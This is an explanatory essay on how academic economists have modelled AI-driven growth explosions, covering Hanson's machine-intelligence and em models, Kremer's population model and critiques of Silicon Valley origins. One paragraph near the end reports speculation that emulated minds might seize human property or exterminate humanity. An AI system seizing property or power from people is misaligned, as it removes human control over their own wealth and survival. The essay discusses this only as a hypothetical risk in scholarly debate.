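# Academic economists on AI takeoff and AI risk

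## Economic growth, AI takeoff and the question of Silicon Valley origins

AI takeoff is a hypothetical transition from artificial intelligence of roughly human ability to far greater capability or far faster economic growth. People who take the idea seriously disagree about how long the transition would last, and about whether one project or the whole world economy would go through it. Since the 1990s a small number of academic economists have studied whether machines that replace human labour would make growth explode, how fast, and how much danger a society should accept in exchange. Robin Hanson built a growth model of machine intelligence in 1998. William Nordhaus of Yale later devised tests for whether an explosion had begun, and in 2017 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of American academic economists, held a conference on AI. Many other economists think an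 explosion is unlikely, and some expect growth to slow.

Much of the dispute over AI takeoff and AI as a threat to humanity concerns where these ideas came from. Critics argue that they grew out of Silicon Valley culture and make little sense outside it.

### The charge

An early version came from London in 1995, when Barbrook and Cameron's *The Californian Ideology* described a West Coast fusion of hippie bohemianism and free-market economics, held together by a shared faith in the liberating power of technology. Late in the essay, they argued that the search for AI shows a wish for slaves who will never rebel. They also mocked the "Extropian cult", a largely Californian movement devoted to life extension, mind uploading and free markets, for dreaming of leaving the human body behind. Barbrook later told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that this mixture could only have arisen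 in 1990s California, and that it now reproduces itself around cryptocurrency and AI. He added that he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's degree to do research in the Bay Area, and had worked from books, magazines and the internet.

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They trace this link through the movements in their acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism (the use of technology to enhance human beings radically), its relatives extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, the rationalist community, effective altruism (the use of evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far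 future matter enormously). Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the evidence: a common descent through transhumanism, overlapping membership, and tens of billions of dollars from technology billionaires. On this account, visions of AI utopia and AI apocalypse belong to the same outlook, and talk of existential risk helps companies escape blame for harm they do now. Gebru and Torres grant that not everyone who wants AGI holds these views. Their account is also less centred on California than its reputation suggests. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres's chief example of someone who belongs to nearly all the movements is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford.

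Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, rejects the accusation but grants that the label has some use, because it picks out premises that quarrelling factions in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as the expectation that the future will get very strange very soon. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them, when an effective altruist may well worry about AI and dismiss transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is factual, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

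An idea's origin affects how much weight agreement about it deserves, though not whether it is true. A hundred people who read the same authors and depend on the same donors provide less evidence than a hundred who reached the same view independently. Academic economists are therefore a good test, because they have their own mathematics and journals, and their habits of thought incline them against the idea of a singularity. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, observes that the most prominent believers in a singularity are computer scientists, while the standard models in macroeconomics assume steady growth. If economists can derive explosive growth from their own premises, Silicon Valley culture cannot be the only source of the idea, but the critics have a point if the only economists who derive it are those who socialized with Extropians. The test is imperfect,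 because Barbrook and Cameron counted economic liberalism as half of the Californian ideology, and a critic could answer that many economists already held that half.

### Production functions and the capital share

Economists start from a production function, an equation for how much an economy can make from its inputs. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is between zero and one. In a competitive economy, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, so α equals the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. Textbooks often set α to one third.

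In growth rates, the same equation is output growth = growth of A + α × growth of capital + (1−α) × growth of labour. Statisticians can measure everything except A, so they compute A's growth as the remainder. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%. With α at one third, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3. That remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). It serves as a measure of technical progress, though it also includes errors in the other figures.

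An economy can use its output to make more capital, but not more labour. More output pays for more machines, which raise output again. Under Cobb-Douglas this feedback weakens over time, because each extra machine adds less than the one before. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the long-run growth rate of output per worker as g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. If g is 1%, growth is 1.5% when α is one third and 10% when α is nine tenths. In this simple model, automation raises α and therefore growth. But automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, while growth rates and the capital share stayed roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. So something in the model is wrong, and a likely source of the error is how it lets machines substitute for people.

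### One input grows a thousandfold

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the cost of machines relative to wages leads firms to raise their ratio of machines to workers by about 2%. Cobb-Douglas fixes σ at exactly one. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows other values:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

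A hypothetical economy starts with one unit each of machines, labour and output. Its stock of machines then grows a thousandfold, and then a thousandfold again, while labour stays constant.

| Elasticity σ | Output after machines grow 1,000-fold | Capital share at that point | Output after machines grow 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 97% | about 250,000 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32 | 50% | 1,000 |
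| 0.5 | just under 2 | 0.1% | just under 2 |

When σ is 2, machines take over production, and output eventually grows almost as fast as the number of machines. Output only roughly doubles if σ is one half, then stops growing permanently because labour has become the bottleneck. Machine owners then earn almost nothing, since machines are plentiful and workers are scarce. Aghion and colleagues call this "weak link" production. Nordhaus makes a similar point about information, writing that consumers may love their iPhones, but "they cannot eat the electronic output". If information and physical inputs are poor substitutes, better computers eventually stop mattering for growth.

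A low elasticity gives less protection against explosive growth than the table suggests, because it holds output back only as long as some essential work still needs people. If machines could do everything that workers do, the economy could expand both inputs a thousandfold, and output would rise a thousandfold whatever the value of σ. Much of the dispute among economists is about whether any essential work will still need people, and for how long.

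### Ideas, and two kinds of explosion

So far A has risen by itself. Growth theorists also try to explain it, with an idea production function that relates new knowledge to research effort and to the knowledge people already have. In a simple version, the knowledge added each year is S × A^φ, where S is research effort. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

growth of A = S / A^(1−φ)

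The path of growth depends on φ. If φ equals one, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. If it is below one, the same number of researchers produces slower and slower growth as knowledge accumulates, which is what economists usually mean when they say that ideas get harder to find. Past discoveries can still help in this case. With φ at one half they do, but research effort has to double each time knowledge quadruples to keep growth constant. Whenever φ is below one, long-run growth of A equals the growth rate of research effort divided by (1−φ), so it depends on a growing supply of researchers and ultimately on population. If φ is above one, growth accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers. Nordhaus reports that empirical economists have not taken such unbounded growth seriously, partly because productivity growth has not accelerated.

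Even with φ below one, machines that can do research could lead to an explosion, because an economy could then build up its research effort like any other capital. The NBER conference models give the conditions under which that would be enough.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates rise without limit, but output is finite at every date. Growth might be 2% this decade, 4% the next and 8% the one after, for example. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time. If output doubles in sixteen years, then in eight, then in four, and each later doubling also takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into thirty-two years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so a Type II result is best read as very rapid growth until the model no longer applies. Aghion and colleagues think the novelist and mathematician Vernor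 Vinge was predicting Type II, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil Type I. A takeoff need not be an explosion in either sense. A jump from 2% growth to a steady 20%, for example, would transform the world within a generation.

### Ricardo, Keynes and Simon

Economists were arguing about machines that replace workers long before the personal computer. In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his main work, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had believed that labour-saving machines benefit every class, but in the new chapter he said he had changed his mind and wrote that the workers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error".

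Ricardo used a numerical example to show how machinery can shrink the fund that pays workers. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for labour. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, and the capitalist lives on the £2,000 of profit. One year he has half the men build a machine, so he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of goods. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages, down from £13,000. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit need not fall, but the wage fund has shrunk by more than half. Ricardo also gave the example of a farmer who will replace fifty men with horses if he can feed the horses with what he spent on the men and get more from the land. Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would go abroad, and he expected new savings to re-employ many of the displaced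 workers over time.

Ricardo also assumed that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". Barbrook and Cameron made much the same assumption in 1995, writing that people would always have to invent, build and maintain the machines. In growth theory, this is the claim that some essential task will always need humans, and theorists of explosive growth ask what happens if it is false.

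John Maynard Keynes was more optimistic. He first presented *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) as a talk in 1928, before the slump. In the essay, he gave the name "technological unemployment" to job losses that come when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and called it a temporary phase. He predicted that within a century living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, and that a fifteen-hour week might be enough to satisfy the urge to work. Such a rise in living standards requires steady, uninterrupted growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year, and Keynes expected the change to come "gradually, not as a catastrophe".

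Herbert Simon, a leading economist and a pioneer of computer science, came closest to the modern question. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965) he called himself a technological radical, and Nordhaus quotes his belief that computers would, within his own era, "be able to do anything a man can do". Yet Simon expected only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity", and Nordhaus finds it hard to hold both views together. In the same year the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". The ideas of complete substitution for human labour and of self-improving machines were therefore both in print by 1965, decades before the culture that Barbrook and Cameron described. But Ricardo, Keynes and Simon had not combined full substitution with capital accumulation and concluded that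 growth would speed up.

### How to judge independence

Three questions help to establish whether an economist's work on takeoff owes anything to Silicon Valley culture:

- Where did the tools come from? A result that follows from textbook growth theory is open to anyone who accepts the textbook.
- Where did the author work, and who paid? An address alone proves little. Charles Jones, one of the three authors of the NBER conference chapter, teaches at Stanford, in the middle of Silicon Valley, and much of his reputation rests on work about why growth does not explode.
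- Whom did the author cite, and for what? Aghion and colleagues cite Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, but they cite them for a hypothesis, and then look for the conditions under which it fails. Borrowing a premise from the same people would be a different matter.

The evidence about a single paper's origins can be mixed. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a plain Cobb-Douglas function and opens with Ricardo, Keynes and Simon. He wrote it at Berkeley's School of Public Health and thanked the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, for its support. But one of his two routes to machine intelligence is the "upload", a computer simulation of a particular human brain, for which he cites his own 1994 article.

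## Hanson's growth model of machine intelligence, 1998

Robin Hanson announced the first draft of his growth model, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on the Extropians' mailing list on 30 September 1998. He told the list that the analysis confirmed simple intuitions that growth rates could rise tenfold or more while wages fell as fast as computer prices. Hanson revised the paper in 2001.

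For two centuries machines have mostly increased the demand for workers, yet Keynes and many computer scientists expected machines to replace most workers eventually. These seem to conflict, and Hanson wanted to reconcile them. In his model both can be true at different times.

### Why computers first raise wages and later lower them

Most jobs in an economy are complements, meaning that doing one well makes it more valuable to do the others well. Within a single job, a machine and a person are substitutes, because it is wasteful to have both do it. Hanson's 2008 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, "Economics Of The Singularity", gives the example of car assembly. When machines took over much of it in the 1920s, machinists and car designers earned more because much more money depended on their work, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less.

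Hanson pictured jobs as a landscape, with the most human ones, such as elite hairdressing, on high ground. Machine work is a sea that rises as computers get cheaper. In his account, machines had so far taken over few jobs, and most people in the remaining jobs had gained from machine work. But if a wide plateau lay just above the water, a small further rise would flood a huge number of jobs at once. Hanson expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were simulated human brains, since a simulated brain would be about as good as a person at almost everything.

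### Adding machine workers to human ones

The simplest version of the model is a Cobb-Douglas function with three inputs:

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

L is labour, M is ordinary computers that help people work, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents are Hanson's deliberately cautious guesses at the share of output that goes to each input. They add up to 0.77 rather than one, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Hanson assumed these diminishing returns so that growth in the model could become steady instead of accelerating forever.

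The rest of the argument depends on one further line:

L = H + U

H is human labour and U is labour by machines good enough to replace people. The plus sign means the two are perfect substitutes, so an extra machine worker adds as much to output as an extra human one.

At first a machine worker would cost far more than it could earn, so U is zero and wages rise in step with output per person. Eventually computers become cheap enough for investors to buy machine workers, and wages then follow the price of the machines. Each machine has to earn enough to cover the interest on its purchase price and the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper. Suppose a machine worker costs $1 million, the interest rate is 10%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35% a year. The machine then has to earn about $450,000 a year. Two years later an equally good machine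 costs $500,000 and has to earn half as much. A person in the same job cannot earn more than the machine, so human wages also halve every two years.

### From 4.3% to 45% a year

If growth is steady and interest rates are constant, the model reduces to one formula:

growth of output = (a + h × n + c × p) / (1 − k − c)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology (1% a year), n is the growth rate of the human population (1.5%) and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (34.7%). h, k and c are the shares of human labour, other capital and computers. k stays at 0.5, and when machine workers arrive, labour's 0.25 moves from h to c.

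| | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human share h | 0.25 | 0 |
| Computer share c | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Top of the fraction | 1% + 0.38% + 0.69% = 2.07% | 1% + 0% + 9.36% = 10.36% |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

(These are continuous rates. Measured from one year to the next, 45% comes to about 57%.)

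The numerator grows fivefold because work that used to depend on slow human population growth now depends on an input whose price halves every two years. The denominator halves because the economy can manufacture its own labour, so extra output leads to more workers as well as more machines.

The result is very sensitive to the shares. When Hanson raised them all by 20%, and lowered general technology growth to keep the starting point the same, the new doubling time fell below six months. The result is just as sensitive to computer prices. The formula gives 25% growth if prices halve every four years instead of two, and 4.3%, no faster than before, if they stop falling when machine workers arrive. So most of the tenfold jump comes from the continued fall in computer prices, and little from the ability to copy workers. Hanson gave a broadly similar estimate in IEEE Spectrum, where he wrote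 that producing workers as quickly as needed could "double or quadruple" growth rates, and that falling computer costs and faster innovation would add the rest.

### Human jobs, learning by doing and gradual automation

Some customers may always want to deal with a real person, if only for the status. Hanson therefore tried a version in which people keep 5% of output instead of nothing. The doubling time is then 27 months rather than 18. Output grows at 31% a year, and because people earn a fixed share of it, the average wage would rise by almost 30% a year.

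In another version, technology improves with experience instead of following a fixed trend. General technology depends on all past output, and computer prices depend on all past computer use. The formula becomes

growth of output = h × n / (1 − k − φ − c/(1 − ψ))

where φ and ψ measure how much experience improves general technology and computers. Hanson chose 0.23 and 0.89, the values that reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. Since 1 − ψ is only 0.11, every point of income that moves to computers counts about nine times in the bottom of the fraction. If h falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. (With the rounded values of φ and ψ it is closer to 15 months.) At 0.24 no steady path exists at all, and the model predicts growth that keeps accelerating. With fixed technology trends, the shift to 0.241 would only have shortened the doubling time to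 14 years.

It is hard to conclude much about the real economy from the learning version, because a difference of one percentage point in labour's share separates ordinary growth from an explosion in the model, and nobody can confidently measure the share that precisely. Hanson presented this version as an illustration and returned to fixed trends for his main results.

The simple model is also unrealistic because machines jump from doing no human jobs to competing for all of them. Hanson's next version has a continuum of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. At any moment, computers do every job below a border job and people do every job above it. The border moves up as computers get cheaper. The human wage is proportional to output per person multiplied by the fraction of jobs that people still do.

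That product explains the rise and fall of wages. If output per person doubles while the human fraction of jobs falls from 90% to 80%, wages rise by 78%. If output per person doubles again later, while the human fraction falls from 20% to 5%, wages halve. The economist Anton Korinek describes a similar path in *The economics of transformative AI*, in which workers probably gain until automation reaches some threshold, and then a sudden collapse follows.

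Wages do not have to collapse in the continuum model. The human wage equals what a computer earns multiplied by the human advantage in the border job. If that advantage has a limit, such as ten times, it eventually stops growing and wages fall with computer prices. But if there are always more jobs at which the human advantage is even larger, wages can keep rising. Hanson left this possibility open, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether such jobs exist.

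Computers could still take over jobs quickly. In one example, the human advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years. A final version of the model, which separates hardware from software and workers' raw labour from their education, gives much the same results.

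### Poor workers and rich owners

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until most people live at subsistence. Rich countries escaped this because their economies grew faster than their populations. Machine workers could multiply as fast as factories could build them, so Hanson concluded that Malthus's argument would apply again.

In the main example, output grows by 45% a year and the machine workforce by about 80%. After ten years, output would be roughly 90 times as large, the workforce about 2,900 times as large, and the wage 1/32 of its starting level. If a machine costs less to keep running than a person needs to live, wages can fall below human subsistence. But if people as a group kept a constant fraction of all capital, their average income would be nearly 80 times as high after ten years.

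Economists who reject much of Hanson's forecast have accepted its Malthusian reasoning. Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, wrote on Econlib that the Malthusian model had failed for biological humans for centuries but "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

### *The Age of Em*

In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) described a version of this future in which the first machines to match people are simulated human brains. He had earlier called these uploads and now called them brain emulations, or "ems". He applied standard results from economics and other fields to a world where ems are cheap, usually assuming competitive markets and little regulation.

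Hanson now bases the wage argument on supply and demand. He told Gizmodo that when people can build em computers quickly, the wage in each type of job must fall to the sum of the rent and running costs of the hardware, the cost of training an em divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If an em charged more, a rival could supply a copy of an equally good worker for less. According to Hanson, about 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful ways of adjusting their minds would provide enough competition to push almost all wages to within a factor of four of hardware costs. The investor Peter McCluskey wanted a more exact figure, and a reply under his review, *The Age of Em* (2016), includes a guess that 10% above subsistence would be typical.

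Ems in this world are poor but not miserable. They need not suffer hunger or disease, they spend their leisure in luxurious virtual reality, and they work perhaps twelve hours a day. They are also extremely able, because employers copy the best workers, and most wages go to copies of about a thousand people. Each em earns little, but there are so many that the share of income going to wages rises.

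In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson explained why he expects the em economy to double every few weeks. An em economy can make workers as fast as it makes machines, so it avoids the diminishing returns to capital that slow an industrial economy. Most growth could come from making more of everything until land and raw materials ran short. Hanson's estimate of the doubling time is based partly on how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass in new equipment, and partly on past jumps in the growth rate of the world economy.

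Hanson's reasoning has changed since 1998. The earlier model had strong diminishing returns to all inputs together and relied on falling computer prices to overcome them. In the book, returns hardly diminish at first, so copying workers is enough alone to produce fast growth. The time it takes to build things, which the 1998 model set to zero, now limits how fast growth can be. The forecast of doubling within weeks therefore needs a separate defence from the older paper's cautious arithmetic.

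Humans become like retirees in the em world. They own everything at first, and Hanson's "reasonable hope" in the book, which Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, is that they keep enough property to live well. But Hanson no longer assumes that they keep a constant fraction of total wealth. He expects humans to invest less well and spend more than ems, so their share eventually becomes small even as the amount they own grows. Those without assets, charity or government support would probably starve.

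### Objections to the growth forecast

Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks, from natural resources to regulation, would prevent it, and that zoning rules alone might be enough. He expected ems to add a few percentage points to annual growth. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and would have been wrong. He granted that obstacles would delay the start of the em economy, but doubted they could last, because a single city or nation that overcame them might dominate the world.

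Hanson's reply is a good answer to the claim that bottlenecks are permanent. It is less convincing about speed, since by his own account the Industrial Revolution took a few centuries. An economy could not double every month if building permits took even a year.

In the 1998 model, all new capital is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it, and it never wears out. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that some capital is much harder to expand than computing power. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take extensive planning and many permits. Slow-growing capital would leave each worker with less equipment, so wages would fall even sooner, which supports Hanson's result on wages. But it would also hold back output, which weakens his result on growth.

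A related problem is that the model's sustained rapid growth depends on how it combines different jobs. L = H + U makes people and machines perfect substitutes within a job, and the continuum version combines jobs with an elasticity of substitution of one, so human jobs can keep a steady 5% share of output while everything else grows explosively. If the elasticity were below one, the remaining human jobs would limit growth, and the 27-month doubling time would be temporary. Many later models of automation focus on this possibility.

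Hanson acknowledged that he had not considered new kinds of jobs. These could keep wages high during the transition, as they have in the past. They would not help much in the long run if machines could learn them as easily as people can, as he assumes ems can.

The most recent doubts are about timing. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, because technology affects output with long and variable lags. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their argument counts against instant adjustment but not against Hanson's long-run result.

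Progress in AI is a bigger problem for Hanson's book *The Age of Em* than for his 1998 paper. The book assumed that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems, or emulated human brains, arrived. The physicist Richard Jones doubted that ems would arrive soon, since evolution did not design the brain with a neat digital layer that engineers could copy. Hanson answered in *Age of Em Criticism* that brain scientists do see familiar design principles in brains. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while other forms of AI have advanced quickly. If that continues, much of what he wrote about em careers and families will not apply. The growth model would still apply, because U can stand for any machine that does a worker's job.

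### Objections about wages and ownership

Some reviewers thought ems would earn more than Hanson expects. The economist Peter St Onge could not see the value of human-like labour falling as low as the cost of running an em, however many workers there were, and the education reformer Neerav Kingsland wondered whether copying oneself might become taboo. Hanson replied that for most of history before industry, the value of extra labour was very low despite taboos against having children. The comparison is imperfect, because land was scarce in farming societies, whereas he assumes plentiful resources early in the em era. His argument from supply is stronger. As long as an em earns more than it costs, somebody will profit by making another one, so a taboo would keep wages up only if it stopped nearly everyone, everywhere, from making copies.

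Caplan also argued that people would copy the most docile workers they could find and treat them as slaves, in which case at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong. Hanson answered in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that docility did not matter much for most of the book. He then challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan did so in *Hanson's Predictions* and lowered his estimate to 80%. After reading about the economics of slavery, Hanson reported in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still found no reason to expect all ems to be slaves. The dispute has little effect on the growth argument, but it affects who gets the income, because in Caplan's scenario humans own all the ems and therefore all the wealth.

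Both scenarios depend on lasting property rights. Caplan pointed out that ems running much faster than people would experience thousands of years in one calendar year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would reach 40% over about a hundred generations. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had expressed a hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two that the em era might last. After he and Hanson debated publicly in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

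Even if property rights hold, averages are misleading because most people own little apart from their ability to work. In *Robots took most jobs insurance*, Hanson proposes a remedy in which a fund buys stocks, bonds and real estate from around the world and splits each holding into two contracts. One contract delivers the assets if automation suddenly takes most jobs by a set date, for example if the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. The other delivers them otherwise. Workers would buy the first kind and investors the second, and the prices would indicate how likely traders thought the event was. For a worker on $30,000 a year facing a 1% annual risk, Hanson puts the cost at about $300 a year. The contracts also depend on property rights surviving the transition, because courts would have to enforce them after most people had lost their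 jobs.

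## The long-run record of growth as evidence for a takeoff

Hanson's 1998 model started from an assumption about what machines could do, but the historical record of growth is evidence that doesn't depend on any view about AI. Growth has sped up greatly before. Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. If a larger economy tends to grow faster, the steady growth of the last century or two may be a pause in this acceleration, and a takeoff would be its resumption.

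The best-known economic argument for such a tendency is about people rather than machines. Michael Kremer, who later shared a Nobel prize for field experiments on poverty, published it while in MIT's economics department. He developed it independently of Silicon Valley, using ordinary growth theory and funding from a National Science Foundation fellowship.

### More people, more ideas, more people

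Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combined two old assumptions. The first is that an invention costs the same to create however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, which everyone can use, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The second, from Malthus, is that population rises until income per person falls back to some fixed level.

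With land fixed, Kremer's production function gives an income per person of A × p^(α−1), where A is technology, p is population and α is labour's exponent. If that income stays constant, population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. With α at two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people. Putting the two assumptions together gives

growth rate of p = c × p

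where c combines research productivity with α. Under exponential growth the growth rate is constant. Here it doubles whenever population doubles.

In this equation, population p grows by c × p² a year, which means that 1/p falls at a constant rate of c a year. Starting from a population p₀, 1/p reaches zero after 1/(c × p₀) years, and at that point p is infinite. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, and it is a Type II explosion.

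In Kremer's basic regression, each extra billion people adds 0.524 percentage points to annual population growth. If growth is proportional to population, the reciprocal of population in billions then falls by 0.00524 a year. It was 0.331 in 1960, when the world had 3.019 billion people, so it would have reached zero, and population would have become infinite, 63 years later, in 2023. In 1960 the engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot did a similar calculation and announced that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumed they were joking.

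Kremer's population series starts a million years ago. If the theory were exactly right, the last column of this table would be constant:

| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.62% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
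| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

It varies by a factor of seven, which is small compared with the growth rate, which varies by a factor of nearly 7,000. The theory therefore seems at least partly right, provided the ancient figures are at all reliable.

### Five places that lost contact

Kremer also had a test that depends less on the exact dates and sizes of ancient populations. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. The inhabitants started with similar technology, and for thousands of years they could hardly exchange ideas. If population drives invention, technology should have advanced faster in the larger places.

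By 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology, as Kremer's model predicted. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, and then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer put the probability of the four surviving societies falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

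The comparison has only five cases, and a large landmass has other advantages, such as more species of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the ranking better than the numbers. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it gave about 0.03 people per square kilometre for Australia and Tasmania, which is close to the estimates, but 0.056 for the Americas, where the estimate is 0.36. Matching the Old World also required a value of c more than six times as high as the one from the world data. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that small, isolated populations invent less, but much weaker evidence for a curve that goes to infinity.

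### The loop breaks

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1%. Kremer explained the slowdown with a fuller version of the model, in which population takes time to catch up with technology, so income per person gradually rises. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, and population growth slows.

This demographic transition is the simplest objection to treating the historical record as evidence for a takeoff. More output no longer leads to more people, so there is no reason to expect the old trend to continue by itself. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, describes the historical loop as running from ideas to output to people and back to ideas. The usual answer to the objection is that machine researchers could restore this loop by taking the place of extra people, an argument that Tom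 Davidson developed in a 2021 report. The historical record supports only half of that argument. It suggests that growth speeds up when more output leads to more inventors, but whether machines can be those inventors has to be judged from evidence about AI.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson read the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (drafted in 1998, revised in 2000), he fitted curves to the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world output. DeLong (1998) relied largely on Kremer's population figures, though Hanson replaced the oldest of them.

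The simplest version adds several exponential curves together. A fast-growing sector can exist for a long time inside a slow economy without anyone noticing. Once it is large enough to dominate the total, the whole economy grows at its pace. Hanson's preferred version also lets old and new sectors help or replace each other. Farming mostly replaced hunting, because both needed the same land, so that transition was sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, which made the industrial transition smoother. He included the growth of the largest animal brains as a forerunner of the human modes:

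| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The 6.3-year doubling time is the rate he thought industry was still approaching.

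If the next jump resembled one of these, the economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Within six years of the first visible effect, it would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson popularised the idea in a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum.

The date is far less certain than the speed. Hanson assumed that each mode multiplies world output by a similar factor before the next one begins. Based on foraging and farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Based on animal brains, it would arrive in 2072, and another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also checked what his curves would have predicted from data up to 1900. The simple sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition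 forty years too late.

Three jumps are a small sample, and one of them was in the size of animal brains. A reader on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" was hardly a prediction, since most people who heard it would be dead before anyone could check. Hanson is more careful in the later abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, where he describes the evidence as only weakly suggesting a growth mode with a doubling time of days.

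### 2025 or 2150?

Hanson's 1998 paper on machine intelligence gives a date that readers can now check. It cites a projection from historical growth trends whose median date for a shift to a doubling time of one to two years, or annual growth of roughly 40% to 100%, was about 2025. Hanson used the projection to argue that readers should not dismiss a 45% growth rate out of hand, and he warned of "large uncertainties". World output grew by about 3% in 2025, a rate at which doubling takes 23 years, and growth stayed in single digits in 2026.

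Missing the median does little to discredit Hanson's forecast, since half the probability lies after it. His account of the present growth mode has fared worse. In his preferred version, industry should have begun to dominate in 2020, with growth rising towards 11% or 12% a year. He repeated in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the economy was slowly approaching a six-year doubling time, but the doubling time has instead lengthened from about 15 years to about 19.

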